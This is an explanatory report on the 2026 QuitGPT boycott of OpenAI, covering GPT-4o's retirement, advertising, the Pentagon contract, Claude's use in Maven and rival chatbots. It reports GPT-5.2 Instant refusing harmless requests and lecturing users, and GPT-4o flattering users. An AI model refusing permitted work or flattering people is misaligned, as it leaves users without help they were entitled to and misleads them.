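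QuitGPT wrote that users had "full-scale emotional breakdowns". *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days of the protest. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and some users wrote of grief and losing a friend. About 13 per cent came from people who relied on it for work, such as a creative professional who called its removal a huge blow to their business. Some posts expressed both attachment and reliance.

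Many users were also angry that OpenAI had given them no choice. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely as others to mention users' rights (28 per cent against 15 per cent), but not clearly more or less likely to express grief.

The posts came from only 381 accounts, and Lai warns that people may exaggerate their feelings for a public audience. The study shows that some users were very upset, but it did not assess anyone's mental health, so it can't confirm that they had breakdowns.

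Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, looked at a much longer period, from August 2025 to March 2026, and collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts. About 22,900 of them gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, and many gave two:

| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 37% |
| Its style or the quality of its replies | 31% |
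| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28% |
| Wider social or ethical concerns | 25% |
| Personalised help and a shared history of work | 11% |

Wu sorted the posts using GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the model people were protesting about. Wu has so far checked the sorting of reasons on a sample of only 200 posts, so the percentages are approximate. Emotional attachment was the most common reason for keeping the model, but across all the posts, the most common subject was how OpenAI had handled the dispute and whether users could trust it, just ahead of people's experiences with GPT-4o.

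Keep4o's supporters might have objected to QuitGPT using them as evidence. More than 3,500 of the posts Wu studied complained about how others portrayed GPT-4o's users, for example as addicted or delusional. QuitGPT treated their distress as a reason to leave ChatGPT, but they wanted to keep using it.

### Advertisements

On 3 February QuitGPT correctly wrote that OpenAI was preparing to add advertisements to ChatGPT. OpenAI began testing them in the United States on 9 February, according to the Danish version of its announcement, *Test af annoncer i ChatGPT* (2026). The organisers had not updated the sentence by 17 February.

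The advertisements appeared only to logged-in adults on the free version and on Go, the $8 plan. People on Plus, Pro, business and education plans did not see them. Free users could turn them off if they accepted fewer messages a day.

OpenAI matched each advertisement to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the advertisements they had responded to. Someone looking up recipes might see an advertisement for meal kits. The company said that advertisers could not see anyone's chats and that advertisements did not influence ChatGPT's answers. It also kept advertisements away from conversations about health, mental health and politics.

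This complaint gave Plus subscribers little reason to cancel, since Plus had no advertisements. Those who cancelled but kept using ChatGPT for free would start seeing them.

Advertising has grown quickly since then. By the end of August it was bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users by then, so this was less than a dollar a year per user, though OpenAI was not showing advertisements to all of them. By October OpenAI was offering advertising in 89 countries, according to its *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

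### Data centres and electricity prices

QuitGPT accused OpenAI of lobbying for the "fast, unregulated expansion" of its data centres, regardless of the effect on the environment or electricity prices. The campaign gave no figures for how much electricity OpenAI used or how much it had added to customers' bills, which makes this the weakest of the five complaints as QuitGPT presented it. Altman said in August 2025 that OpenAI would spend trillions of dollars on data centres, Roytburg reported. That plan is not evidence that OpenAI opposed regulation, and its effect on household bills depends on local power supplies and on who pays for new power stations and lines.

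Switching chatbots also does little about this problem. Someone who moves from ChatGPT to Gemini still uses a data centre, but one run by Google. To save electricity, they would have to use AI less or choose a model that needs less computing power.

### The nonprofit mission

OpenAI was founded as a nonprofit to benefit all of humanity, and QuitGPT wrote that it had "abandoned that goal to make money". Whether it has is a matter of interpretation. The nonprofit still appoints the company's board, but other shareholders own most of the company and will want a return.

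The mission is also so broad that OpenAI can use it to justify very different decisions. In its February announcement, the company discussed advertising under the heading "Mission alignment" and argued that advertisements help pay for free access to AI. QuitGPT saw the advertisements as a reason to leave. If the board stopped OpenAI from doing something profitable because it conflicted with the mission, that would be stronger evidence against QuitGPT's accusation.

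### Which complaints applied to other AI companies too?

The complaint that OpenAI abandoned its nonprofit status is the most specific to the company, since Google, for example, was never a nonprofit. The advertising complaint was also about OpenAI's decision for its own product, although QuitGPT worried that other companies would copy it.

Data centres and emotional dependence are issues for every large AI company. A survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) found that 27 per cent of American adults who use the internet had significant emotional or social interactions with chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot, two of which QuitGPT recommended as alternatives.

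Any chatbot that agrees too readily with its users could reinforce a delusion. QuitGPT had some reason to single out OpenAI, because ChatGPT had the most users and GPT-4o was known for flattering them. But the campaign could quote a figure of half a million only because OpenAI had published its estimate. A competitor could have had a higher rate without the public knowing. If critics use such figures only against the company that releases them, other companies will have less reason to release theirs.

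### Complaints about ChatGPT's quality

ChatGPT's customers had several complaints in early 2026 that had nothing to do with Trump. Some users found the writing of GPT-5.2, then its main model, "unwieldy" and "hard to read". When someone raised this at a developer event in January, Altman replied, "I think we just screwed that up," according to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*. He said OpenAI had put most of its effort into reasoning and coding.

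Others disliked being lectured. The everyday model, GPT-5.2 Instant, sometimes refused harmless requests or opened with a long explanation of what it could not do. When asked for help with the path of an arrow in a long-distance archery scenario, it began by ruling out anything that might help someone hit a real target. It also tended to reassure people who had not asked for it. When someone asked why they couldn't find love in San Francisco, it began by telling them they were not broken. Some users felt "infantilized" and cancelled their subscriptions, according to Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT’s New Update Will ‘Reduce the Cringe’ Factor*. OpenAI announced a replacement on 3 March in *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) and conceded that the old model could be preachy and "cringe".

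OpenAI may have caused some of this by trying to fix the problems that QuitGPT complained about. In April 2025 it withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered users too much, as Wu notes. In October it described training ChatGPT to calm people in distress, and its sample reply to a user with delusions included an instruction to take slow breaths. By early 2026, people who only wanted information were complaining that ChatGPT kept telling them to take a breath. With hundreds of millions of users, ChatGPT will sometimes mistake ordinary frustration for a crisis, so making it more cautious for vulnerable users risks irritating other users.

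OpenAI then retired GPT-4o for good. OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that the model would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, and said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. Of 900 million weekly users, 0.1 per cent is 900,000 people, though the true number was probably lower because fewer people use ChatGPT on any one day than in a whole week. OpenAI had restored the model for paying subscribers, so most of those who still used it probably had a subscription to cancel. If even a quarter of 900,000 people had cancelled, that would be 225,000 cancellations, more than the 200,000 or so that QuitGPT's organisers later estimated for their whole campaign.

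There is no direct evidence that so many did. Posting about Keep4o peaked around 13 February, but only 2.3 per cent of the posts with enough text for Wu to classify were mainly about alternatives, such as moving to another chatbot. Most protesters seem to have been trying to change OpenAI's mind rather than planning to leave. Once they had failed, though, they had less reason to keep paying.

All of this happened within a few weeks. OpenAI started testing advertisements on 9 February, MIT Technology Review published its article on QuitGPT on 10 February, and OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o on 13 February. Someone who cancelled that week might have been reacting to any of these events, or to several. Alfred Stephen, for example, cancelled over both ChatGPT's coding and Brockman's donation.

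Politics could still matter to people who had other reasons to leave. People who are already unhappy with a product give up less by boycotting it, so QuitGPT probably found it easier to persuade ChatGPT's customers in February 2026 than it would have a year earlier. OpenAI asked Stephen why he was leaving and presumably asked others too, so it may know how often politics was the deciding reason, but it has not published their answers.

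## What happened to the campaign after OpenAI's Pentagon contract?

On 27 February 2026, OpenAI agreed to let the US military use its models on classified computer networks. Until then, QuitGPT had mainly been a protest about political donations and ICE. Four days after the agreement, its supporters chanted about robot wars outside OpenAI's headquarters.

The Pentagon had already signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI in July 2025, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting". QuitGPT did not include OpenAI's contract among the complaints it listed on its website in February. The contract became the campaign's best-known cause only after Anthropic fell out with the government.

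### Anthropic's refusal and OpenAI's deal

Early in 2026 the Pentagon wanted to extend these agreements to its classified networks. Anthropic would agree only if the contract forbade using its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon replied that it had no intention of spying on Americans, but that the law, not a private company, should set the limits. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in a statement quoted by Local News Matters (2026) that the company could not "in good conscience accede to their request."

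On Friday 27 February, Trump ordered the government to phase out Anthropic's products within six months. The Pentagon said it would label the company a "supply-chain risk", a label it had previously used only for foreign adversaries. Sam Altman had publicly backed Anthropic earlier that day. A few hours later, he announced that OpenAI had its own deal with the Pentagon, according to *OpenAI’s Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (Nolan, 2026) in Fortune.

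OpenAI defended the agreement on Saturday, claiming that it had more safeguards than any earlier deal for classified AI work, including Anthropic's. By then the United States and Israel had begun bombing Iran. Trump announced the strikes less than a day after Altman announced the contract, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s*. Many customers therefore learned of the contract and the war in the same weekend, which probably made the reaction angrier.

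On Monday 2 March, Altman told employees in a message he later posted on X that OpenAI "shouldn't have rushed" the announcement and had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". He had already asked Emil Michael, the Pentagon official responsible for research and engineering, to rework the contract. The two sides agreed on new wording but had not yet signed it, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal*.

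The Pentagon formally notified Anthropic of its new designation on 5 March, although many reports had treated it as settled on 27 February. By then someone had leaked a memo in which Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater". Platformer reported that he apologised for the memo's tone and said it was out of date. A federal judge overturned the designation in late August, according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026).

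### What did the changes to the contract cover?

OpenAI's contract allowed the Pentagon to use the company's AI "for all lawful purposes", with specific limits. OpenAI published only extracts from the contract, so the table is based on those and on public statements by its staff.

| Subject | Contract as signed on 27 February | Change announced on 2 March |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance of Americans | No unconstrained monitoring of their private information | No intentional domestic surveillance |
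| Data bought from companies | Not mentioned | No deliberate tracking or monitoring of Americans with it |
| Intelligence agencies such as the NSA | An OpenAI executive said the contract did not cover intelligence work | Altman said they would need a further change to the contract |
| Autonomous weapons | OpenAI said its AI could not direct them | None announced |

The second change was the most important. American agencies can legally buy people's location records and browsing histories from data brokers without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but an AI system could combine millions of them into detailed accounts of people's lives. Samir Jain, of the Center for Democracy & Technology, told Nolan that combining data this way could in effect be mass surveillance and that no law prevented it.

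OpenAI's original wording might have allowed this, because it covered only "private information". When someone on X asked about bought data, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, Katrina Mulligan, replied that the Pentagon had no legal authority to analyse it at scale. She was wrong, as the Pentagon had been buying such data for years. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* pointed this out, citing a declassified 2022 intelligence report. The new wording at least dealt with the problem directly.

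Critics then turned to the words "intentionally" and "deliberate". A former Pentagon official who had worked on military AI called "intentional" a "get out of jail free card". When American agencies intercept foreigners' communications, they also collect messages from Americans, and they consider this legal because the Americans were not the target. An agency could use OpenAI's model to search those messages and still maintain it had not intentionally spied on Americans.

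Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, doubted that the Pentagon would count compiling a file on a citizen from government and commercial databases as "surveillance". He also did not believe that the contract really excluded the NSA. Carson co-founded Public First, which Anthropic helps to fund, so he was not neutral. But Alan Rozenshtein, a former national security lawyer at the Justice Department, also thought that OpenAI could settle the matter only by publishing the contract. Mulligan wrote that she did not feel obliged to share its wording.

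The changes did not address another problem Jain raised. The contract referred to existing laws and Pentagon policies, and nothing OpenAI had published would stop the Pentagon from changing its policies later.

Altman also offered a more basic defence of OpenAI at a conference on 5 March, saying that "the government is supposed to be more powerful than private companies". This has some merit, because an elected government answers to voters for how it fights and Altman does not. Even Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who now criticises its military work, worries that companies are making wartime decisions that should belong to states. But this argument supports selling AI to the military without conditions. OpenAI had told its customers that it had secured conditions, and they could not check whether these were strong enough.

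### What did The Intercept's lawsuit reveal?

In September, The Intercept published two articles based on more than 400 pages of Pentagon contract documents. It had sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. The Intercept disclosed that it is suing OpenAI for using its articles to train ChatGPT.

One document described special OpenAI models for national security with "minimal refusal rates". The public version of ChatGPT refused a request to rank targets for drone strikes. A model that rarely refused requests would be more useful to the military and have fewer safeguards.

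OpenAI said this was an early Pentagon draft, that it had rejected the wording, and that the signed contract did not include it. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, withdrew that confirmation hours later, and several days after that said the document was not final. OpenAI could well be right, since negotiators often remove clauses from drafts. But The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and none of those it received was marked as a draft. A separate page, signed on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI accepted some version of this amendment that day. The 27 February version has a section with the same heading, but the government blacked out all the text below it.

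The documents do establish that the Pentagon wanted a model that seldom refused. They don't establish that OpenAI agreed to provide one.

The February amendment also says that OpenAI's engineers may work in "warfighting support settings", including the commands that run military operations. OpenAI had presented its engineers as a safeguard, because they would be "in the loop" and could notice misuse. The amendment says their job includes helping government staff install and use the system. They could do both, but an engineer whose job is to make the system useful to a commander may be slow to object to how the commander uses it.

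The amendment has a section called "System Oversight" that might explain how OpenAI can check what the military does, but the government blacked out all of it. The Intercept found no such section in the documents about Google and xAI, but it was still waiting for those companies' contracts covering classified networks, so OpenAI's section may not be unusual.

Neither article describes a signed version of the changes announced on 2 March. OpenAI said in September that its signed agreement rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and "high-stakes automated decisions". Customers still largely had to take the company's word for it, as they had in March.

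### The rally outside OpenAI's headquarters

QuitGPT's supporters gathered outside OpenAI's San Francisco offices on the evening of 3 March. They carried signs reading "Sam Altman is watching you" and chalked "No killer robots" on the pavement. Security guards kept people off the company's property.

Estimates of attendance vary. Platformer's reporter, who was there, counted about three dozen people, while Futurism's *Against the Machine* put the number at around fifty. A photographer at the scene estimated about a hundred in thomashunter.name's *SF OpenAI Pentagon Protest 01* (2026). These could all be right, since people come and go during a protest. Even a hundred is far fewer than the 2.5 million participants QuitGPT was claiming that week. But Platformer described the rally as spur-of-the-moment, and canceling a subscription is much easier than attending a protest on a windy Tuesday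 evening.

Altman had admitted his mistake and announced the changes the day before the rally, so it can't have caused either. Some protesters had heard about the changes but were unconvinced. Niki Dupuis, who lives in San Francisco, told Local News Matters that nothing made public so far showed that OpenAI's limits were as strict as Anthropic's.

The Pentagon contract brought in people who might not have joined a protest about donations to Trump. One 26-year-old tech worker said he didn't normally go to protests. River Bellamy, a software engineer, was most upset that the government was trying to crush Anthropic for turning down a contract. "People have the right to say no to a contract," he told Platformer. OpenAI had objected to the government's treatment of Anthropic, but many protesters still thought it had betrayed its rival by taking the work. Others had come mainly for reasons unrelated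 to the military, and some had read only a headline or two about the contract.

Not all of them were former OpenAI customers. Most of those who spoke to Platformer used AI regularly, and many had recently left ChatGPT, but several had always used Claude instead. Megan Matson, quoted by Futurism, refused to use any AI.

QuitGPT also began demanding that OpenAI make a public, legally binding commitment not to help develop mass surveillance tools or fully autonomous weapons, according to Open Magazine's *‘QuitGPT’* (2026). OpenAI could reply that it had already ruled these out, but neither its unpublished contract nor Altman's non-binding posts on X met the demand.

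This demand would be harder for OpenAI to meet than the one about donations, but it had broader appeal. A Republican who was happy with Brockman's donation might still object to the government using AI to watch Americans.

Protests continued through March. On March 6, demonstrators displayed model robots in front of the Capitol in Washington. Later that month, QuitGPT members joined a march of nearly 200 people in San Francisco calling for a pause in advanced AI development, according to Tech Newsday's *AI safety groups protest in San Francisco, demand development pause* (2026). The march began outside the headquarters of Anthropic, so some QuitGPT members were protesting against a company whose chatbot their campaign recommended.

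### Campuses, school clubs and dance parties

By May, QuitGPT's organisers were trying to turn online support into local groups. They told psstpsst that they had people organising at Harvard, Stanford, Columbia, Middlebury, Northeastern and the University of Edinburgh.

The organisers' best example was Edinburgh, where one person had collected 500 signatures asking the university to cancel its ChatGPT contract. The organisers said the contract was worth more than $1 million a year. If so, it brings OpenAI as much revenue as about 4,200 Plus subscribers. A university also makes one decision for thousands of people, and students and staff can keep pressing it in person. The organisers did not say how the university had responded.

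In Minnesota, a group of high school students from a conservative town contacted the campaign through a mutual friend. They set up a table at a protest, handed out stickers and flyers, and began trying to start QuitGPT clubs at other schools in the state. The campaign's organisers said this was not their idea. The clubs are probably more useful for publicity and training future activists than for reducing OpenAI's income, since teenagers who use the free version have no subscription to cancel.

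The campaign also inspired parties. A group called Fuzznoise was planning a "QuitGPT rave" at the University of California, Berkeley, on the same day as another party in Vermont. The organisers saw dancing as a fitting protest against "inhumane tech", and said they didn't take themselves too seriously. All of this comes from the organisers, who had an interest in describing a growing movement and gave no attendance figures for the clubs or the parties.

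In June, after reports that OpenAI had taken a first step towards selling shares to the public, QuitGPT issued a statement comparing the company to a "greedy optimization" algorithm, which takes whatever looks best at each step without planning ahead. QuitGPT argued that OpenAI chased short-term gains and ignored the long-term consequences. Tom's Guide covered the statement but thought the campaign was unlikely to slow the adoption of AI on its own.

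### From subscriptions to elections

Since the summer, QuitGPT's organisers have put much of their effort into Bleeding the Future, their campaign against Leading the Future, the super PAC that Brockman helped to fund. The campaign's supporters ask politicians to sign a pledge to reject the super PAC, and its website has a tracker headed "Did ChatGPT Buy Your Rep?" By mid-September, signers included Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts and Representatives Greg Casar of Texas and Pat Ryan of New York, all Democrats.

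Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, had been making the same argument since at least early August. According to the progressive news site Common Dreams, he predicted that Leading the Future would become "as toxic as AIPAC", the pro-Israel lobbying group whose support many progressives now see as a liability.

Super PACs can't give to candidates, so those who sign the pledge have no money to return. If Leading the Future buys advertisements praising a signer, the signer can only denounce them. QuitGPT's sign-up form, Action Network's *No AI money in politics*, therefore asks politicians both to reject the funding and to publicly condemn the super PAC. Someone like Markey gives up little by signing, since he has proposed AI regulation and was never likely to receive the industry's help. A signature from Representative Ritchie Torres of New York would be more significant,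 because Leading the Future endorsed him and spent more than $1 million supporting him.

QuitGPT again did not clearly distinguish companies from the people who run them. It wrote that "ChatGPT & Palantir" had built the super PAC, but then named individuals as the backers: Brockman, Marc Andreessen and the Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale.

Casar said the effort to make the group toxic was having an impact, according to Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'* (2026). The article appeared on 1 October, the day after the public learned that Brockman would not make his second $25 million gift. But Brockman had told his staff of this decision in June, before Casar's appeal in August. Leading the Future also spent far less on the general election than on the primaries. Rick Claypool, of the campaign finance watchdog Public Citizen, told Sledge that AI companies had underestimated how much people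 hated data centres and feared for their jobs. That anger extended well beyond QuitGPT, though the campaign may have helped direct it at one super PAC.

The sign-up form, still online in late September, was written for the November elections, which are now over. The boycott has no end date. By the organisers' terms it continues, because OpenAI has not published a binding commitment on surveillance and weapons, and the Brockmans have not promised to stop giving to Trump's super PAC.

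### Gary Marcus and a boycott of all generative AI

On 9 September Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of chatbots, called for a much broader boycott in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (Marcus, 2026). He argued that the leading companies were knowingly doing something dangerous and irreversible without the public's consent. He was responding partly to Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic employee who had just put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Hubinger had also written that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for controlling AI much more capable than people.

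Marcus himself does not expect extinction, but he fears smaller catastrophes, such as AI-designed pathogens, wars that begin with disinformation, and attacks on critical infrastructure. He thinks the problem with large language models is that they are too unreliable to trust, not that they are too clever. He does not object to older, more predictable kinds of AI, such as route planners, and would end the boycott if the companies got their "house in order". He also anticipated the objection that China would carry on regardless, and answered that the United States should make a deal with it.

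QuitGPT's organisers had told psstpsst in May that "we are not an anti-AI movement". Marcus isn't against all AI either, but the two boycotts ask for different things. Switching from ChatGPT to Claude meets QuitGPT's demand but not Marcus's, because Claude is also a large language model. OpenAI's leaders could address QuitGPT's objections by changing how they use their money and whom they sell to, whereas Marcus wants the companies to solve a technical problem that they admit they don't yet know how to solve.

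His boycott is also much harder to join. QuitGPT grew quickly because people could leave ChatGPT and still use another chatbot, whereas Marcus is asking them to do without one. But QuitGPT's position had become less clear by September. On the sign-up form for its election campaign, it complained that "AI is being forced on us" at work, at university and online, and described a world in which AI replaces workers, artists and relationships. This seems inconsistent with the organisers' earlier advice to switch to Gemini.

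## Were the recommended alternatives any different?

QuitGPT's organisers changed their advice on chatbots within two weeks. On 3 February they told people who "really need a chatbot" to use an open-source one, whose code anyone can inspect, and named only Confer. They added that "even Claude or Gemini" were better than ChatGPT. By 17 February they were also recommending two other small services, Alpine and Lumo, and listing Claude and Gemini as "corporate options".

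The organisers had from the start asked people to avoid Elon Musk's chatbot, Grok, but now they advised "strongly" against it. They also argued that large companies were doing much more to enable authoritarianism than small ones. On that reasoning, Claude and Gemini were second-best choices.

Farrant (2026), in *'Cancel ChatGPT'*, gave the full list in early March, but other coverage left out the small services. Tom's Guide's *700,000 users are ditching ChatGPT* named Claude, Gemini and Perplexity (an AI search service) as the three main competitors organisers were directing people to. Neither version of the campaign's list included Perplexity.

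### How private were they?

Confer is a project of Moxie Marlinspike, who founded the encrypted messaging app Signal. It encrypts conversations with a key that stays on the user's device, according to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *What if your chatbot was end-to-end encrypted?* A free account allows 20 messages a day, and unlimited use costs about $35 a month, according to IBTimes UK's *Go Ahead, Tell It Everything*. Someone who moved from ChatGPT Plus to a paid Confer account would spend about $180 more a year.

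Lumo comes from Proton, the company behind the email service Proton Mail. Proton says that it keeps no logs of conversations on its servers and cannot read the chats that users save. But Lumo needs the unencrypted text of a question to answer it. In a Privacy Guides forum thread, *Signal creator Moxie Marlinspike wants to do for AI what he did*, one commenter pointed out that Proton has access to the text before encrypting it. Confer processes the text in a sealed part of the server that its operator is not supposed to be able to access. Lumo had no such protection at the time, so its users had to trust Proton not to read their questions.

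Proton also advertised Lumo as fully open source. The European Open Source AI Index, which rates how open AI systems are, called it the least open "open" assistant it had listed and said Proton left people to guess which language models Lumo used.

The organisers did not explain who ran Alpine or how it protected its users, even though their campaign asked people to judge a chatbot by the people behind it.

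Claude and Gemini offered little extra privacy. According to heise online's *Confer*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can all read their users' conversations if necessary, even when users have opted out of training.

### Claude in the Iran war

Many people left ChatGPT for Claude because of OpenAI's Pentagon contract, but the US military was already using Claude in a war. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, the day after Trump ordered the government to phase out Anthropic's products. They hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours with the help of Palantir's Maven Smart System, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Maven uses Claude, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026). OpenAI had signed its contract for classified networks only the day before the attack, so its models are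 unlikely to have played a part in the first strikes.

Reports disagree about what Claude did in Maven. The Next Web wrote that Maven used Claude and other AI tools to generate targets, rank them and match them with weapons. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) described Claude as an add-on that made Maven easier to operate but did not itself recommend targets. Important parts of Maven predate large language models.

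Defense One gave more detail and better reasons than The Next Web, which may have credited Claude with what Maven does as a whole. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials said Maven had identified top-priority targets and helped choose weapons. But outsiders cannot inspect the system, and even Defense One said only that Claude "appears" to be an add-on.

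On the first day of the war, a missile hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed at least 120 children. The building had once been part of the military base next door. Defense One, citing the Pentagon's preliminary investigation, reported that the school was fenced off between 2013 and 2016 and that the Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed the change. Out-of-date records can mislead any targeting system, with or without Claude, but a faster system gives people less time to notice the error. A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, though planners had probably prepared many beforehand and could work on several at once.

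Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that he did not know what part Claude had played in the strike. He also said that the military had respected Anthropic's principle that a human makes the final decision. The Next Web objected that he could not know this without knowing how the military had used the model.

In simulated trials by the testing company Vals AI, Claude Opus 5.5 marked an Iranian primary school as a military target about 70 per cent of the time, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* (2026). Anthropic released that model months after the Minab strike, so the test can't show what happened there.

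Anthropic's two conditions, on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, allow AI to help choose targets if a person approves each strike. So do the demands QuitGPT later made of OpenAI. Claude was therefore acceptable by the campaign's standard, but people who didn't want to pay for any AI that helps choose what to bomb had no reason to prefer it to ChatGPT.

The campaign also recommended Google's Gemini. Google designed the original Maven to analyse military video, then withdrew in 2018 after its employees objected, according to Defense One. By July 2025 it was working for the Pentagon again, under a contract with the same maximum value as OpenAI's.

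The military used Grok against Iran too. *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) reports that the Trump administration said so in a federal lawsuit, where it was defending one of Musk's data centres.

### Anthropic's political money

Anthropic also spends heavily on politics, though not on Trump. On 12 February, as QuitGPT was first attracting wide attention, the company said it was giving $20 million to Public First, the rival of Leading the Future that favours stronger AI regulation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). In July Anthropic (2026) announced another $20 million. The $40 million total is more than the Brockmans gave MAGA Inc., and it came from the company itself.

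Anthropic gave the money to Public First Action, the network's nonprofit arm, on condition that it be spent on public education and policy work, not elections. But the nonprofit also passed nearly $10 million to a super PAC that backed Alex Bores in New York, Axios reported. When Anthropic pays for the education work, the nonprofit can spend more of its other donors' money on elections, so the condition probably makes less difference than it seems. The public can't easily check, because Public First Action does not disclose its donors. It had raised $80 million by the end of June, according to an article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office.

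In May, Amodei gave $1 million of his own money, without that condition, to Public First's super PAC, which can spend it on elections. Five other Anthropic employees together gave more than $2 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026). The Examiner also listed $5,000 from OpenAI. OpenAI had said in June that it gave nothing to super PACs, so that money may have come from an employee.

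In April Anthropic also set up an ordinary PAC, funded by its employees, to give to candidates from both parties, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026). QuitGPT's original test for OpenAI's leaders ruled out any donation to Republicans, so an Anthropic executive who contributed to the PAC would fail it. But the campaign objected mainly to money for Trump, and it would be unfair to equate that with a donation to a moderate Republican who wants AI safety rules.

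OpenAI's and Anthropic's positions on regulation are closer than their leaders' donations suggest. Anthropic wants governments to be able to fine AI companies and, if necessary, block models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. Leading the Future, which the Brockmans helped fund, wants lighter rules, but OpenAI itself endorsed an Illinois AI safety bill this year. The article on Lieu's website described the differences between the two political networks as "far more nuanced" than being for or against regulation.

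### Five companies compared

Google and Microsoft courted Trump too. Both donated to his January 2025 inauguration fund, and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, attended the ceremony. QuitGPT did not recommend Microsoft's chatbot, Copilot, which made sense because Microsoft is one of OpenAI's main owners. Ethical Consumer's *ChatGPT* also criticised Google and Microsoft for together supplying the Israeli military with technology for searching intelligence and intercepted communications.

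| Company | Political money | Immigration enforcement | Military work |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | NBC News: the Brockmans gave MAGA Inc. $25 million in September 2025 | FedScoop: ICE scored job applicants with GPT-4 in early 2026 | The Intercept: contract for classified networks, February 2026 |
| Anthropic | Anthropic, July 2026: $40 million to Public First Action | Techyes: partner in a DHS pilot scheme, 2024 | The Next Web, June 2026: Claude is part of Maven |
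| Google | $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund, January 2025 | Unclear | The Intercept: contract worth up to $200 million, July 2025 |
| Microsoft | Gift to Trump's inaugural fund, January 2025 | FedScoop, 2026: an ICE translation tool involved Azure | Ethical Consumer: technology for Israel's military |
| xAI | Elon Musk spent more than $250 million on the 2024 elections | Unclear | Akram-Boshar, June 2026: Grok used in strikes on Iran |

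"Unclear" does not mean that ICE avoids a company's products, because reports do not name the models behind all of the agency's tools.

OpenAI differs from the two larger companies QuitGPT recommended mainly in the Brockmans' gift and the résumé tool. The three companies differ only slightly in their military work. Musk's spending makes Grok the worst choice by the campaign's standards.

### Is it enough for a rival to be less bad?

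QuitGPT could make an example of OpenAI even if Anthropic and Google weren't blameless. If Google's executives see that OpenAI lost customers over a $25 million donation, they have a reason not to make one themselves, even if some of those customers now pay Google.

This works better for donations than for military contracts. Google also had a Pentagon contract, yet it gained customers. Its executives could reasonably conclude that military work is safe as long as another company gets the bad publicity. To prevent this, the organisers would have to be willing to boycott Google or Anthropic next, and customers to switch again.

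Anthropic's position could also change after people had switched. In early March a columnist for MediaPost moved from ChatGPT to Claude, then noted that Amodei was reportedly negotiating with the Pentagon again.

In October, the software and security engineer Micah Lee (2026) argued in *Just say no to OpenAI and Anthropic* that paying either company supports people who are gambling with life on Earth to stay in power. Lee recommends open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Lee estimates that these models are about four months behind the best commercial ones. Users can also switch between the companies that host them, so they don't depend on any single one.

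Lee's advice answers the objection that a boycott only moves money between similar companies, but it is much harder to follow. Even the smaller of Lee's two favourite models needs far more memory than most people's computers have. Both models come from Z.ai, a Chinese company, and Lee warns against opening an account with it because its coding tool secretly uploaded users' code. Lee suggests using the models through services such as Tinfoil, which process chats in sealed hardware. These services are quite similar to Confer, QuitGPT's first recommendation.

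### How easy was it to leave?

Cancelling a subscription takes about ten seconds, as Rutger Bregman estimated, but moving to another chatbot takes longer. The local television station FOX 13 reported that analysts advised people to download their old conversations first. Downloading saves the conversations but doesn't automatically transfer them to another chatbot.

ChatGPT also stores facts about its users, such as their job or how they like answers written. Users can ask it to list these facts and then paste the list into another chatbot. Anthropic's import tool uses much the same process and supplies the request to paste into ChatGPT. This takes a few minutes, though users should check the list for mistakes and for anything they would rather not give to another company.

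What people gained or lost by switching depended on what they used ChatGPT for. Tom's Guide recommended Claude for writing and coding, and Gemini for people who already used Gmail and Google Docs. It said switching still involved trade-offs but no longer meant settling for a less capable chatbot.

Avoiding AI altogether is harder than switching chatbots, because AI is built into search engines, email, banking and maps, as KESQ's *Is it actually possible to boycott AI in 2026?* (2026) pointed out.

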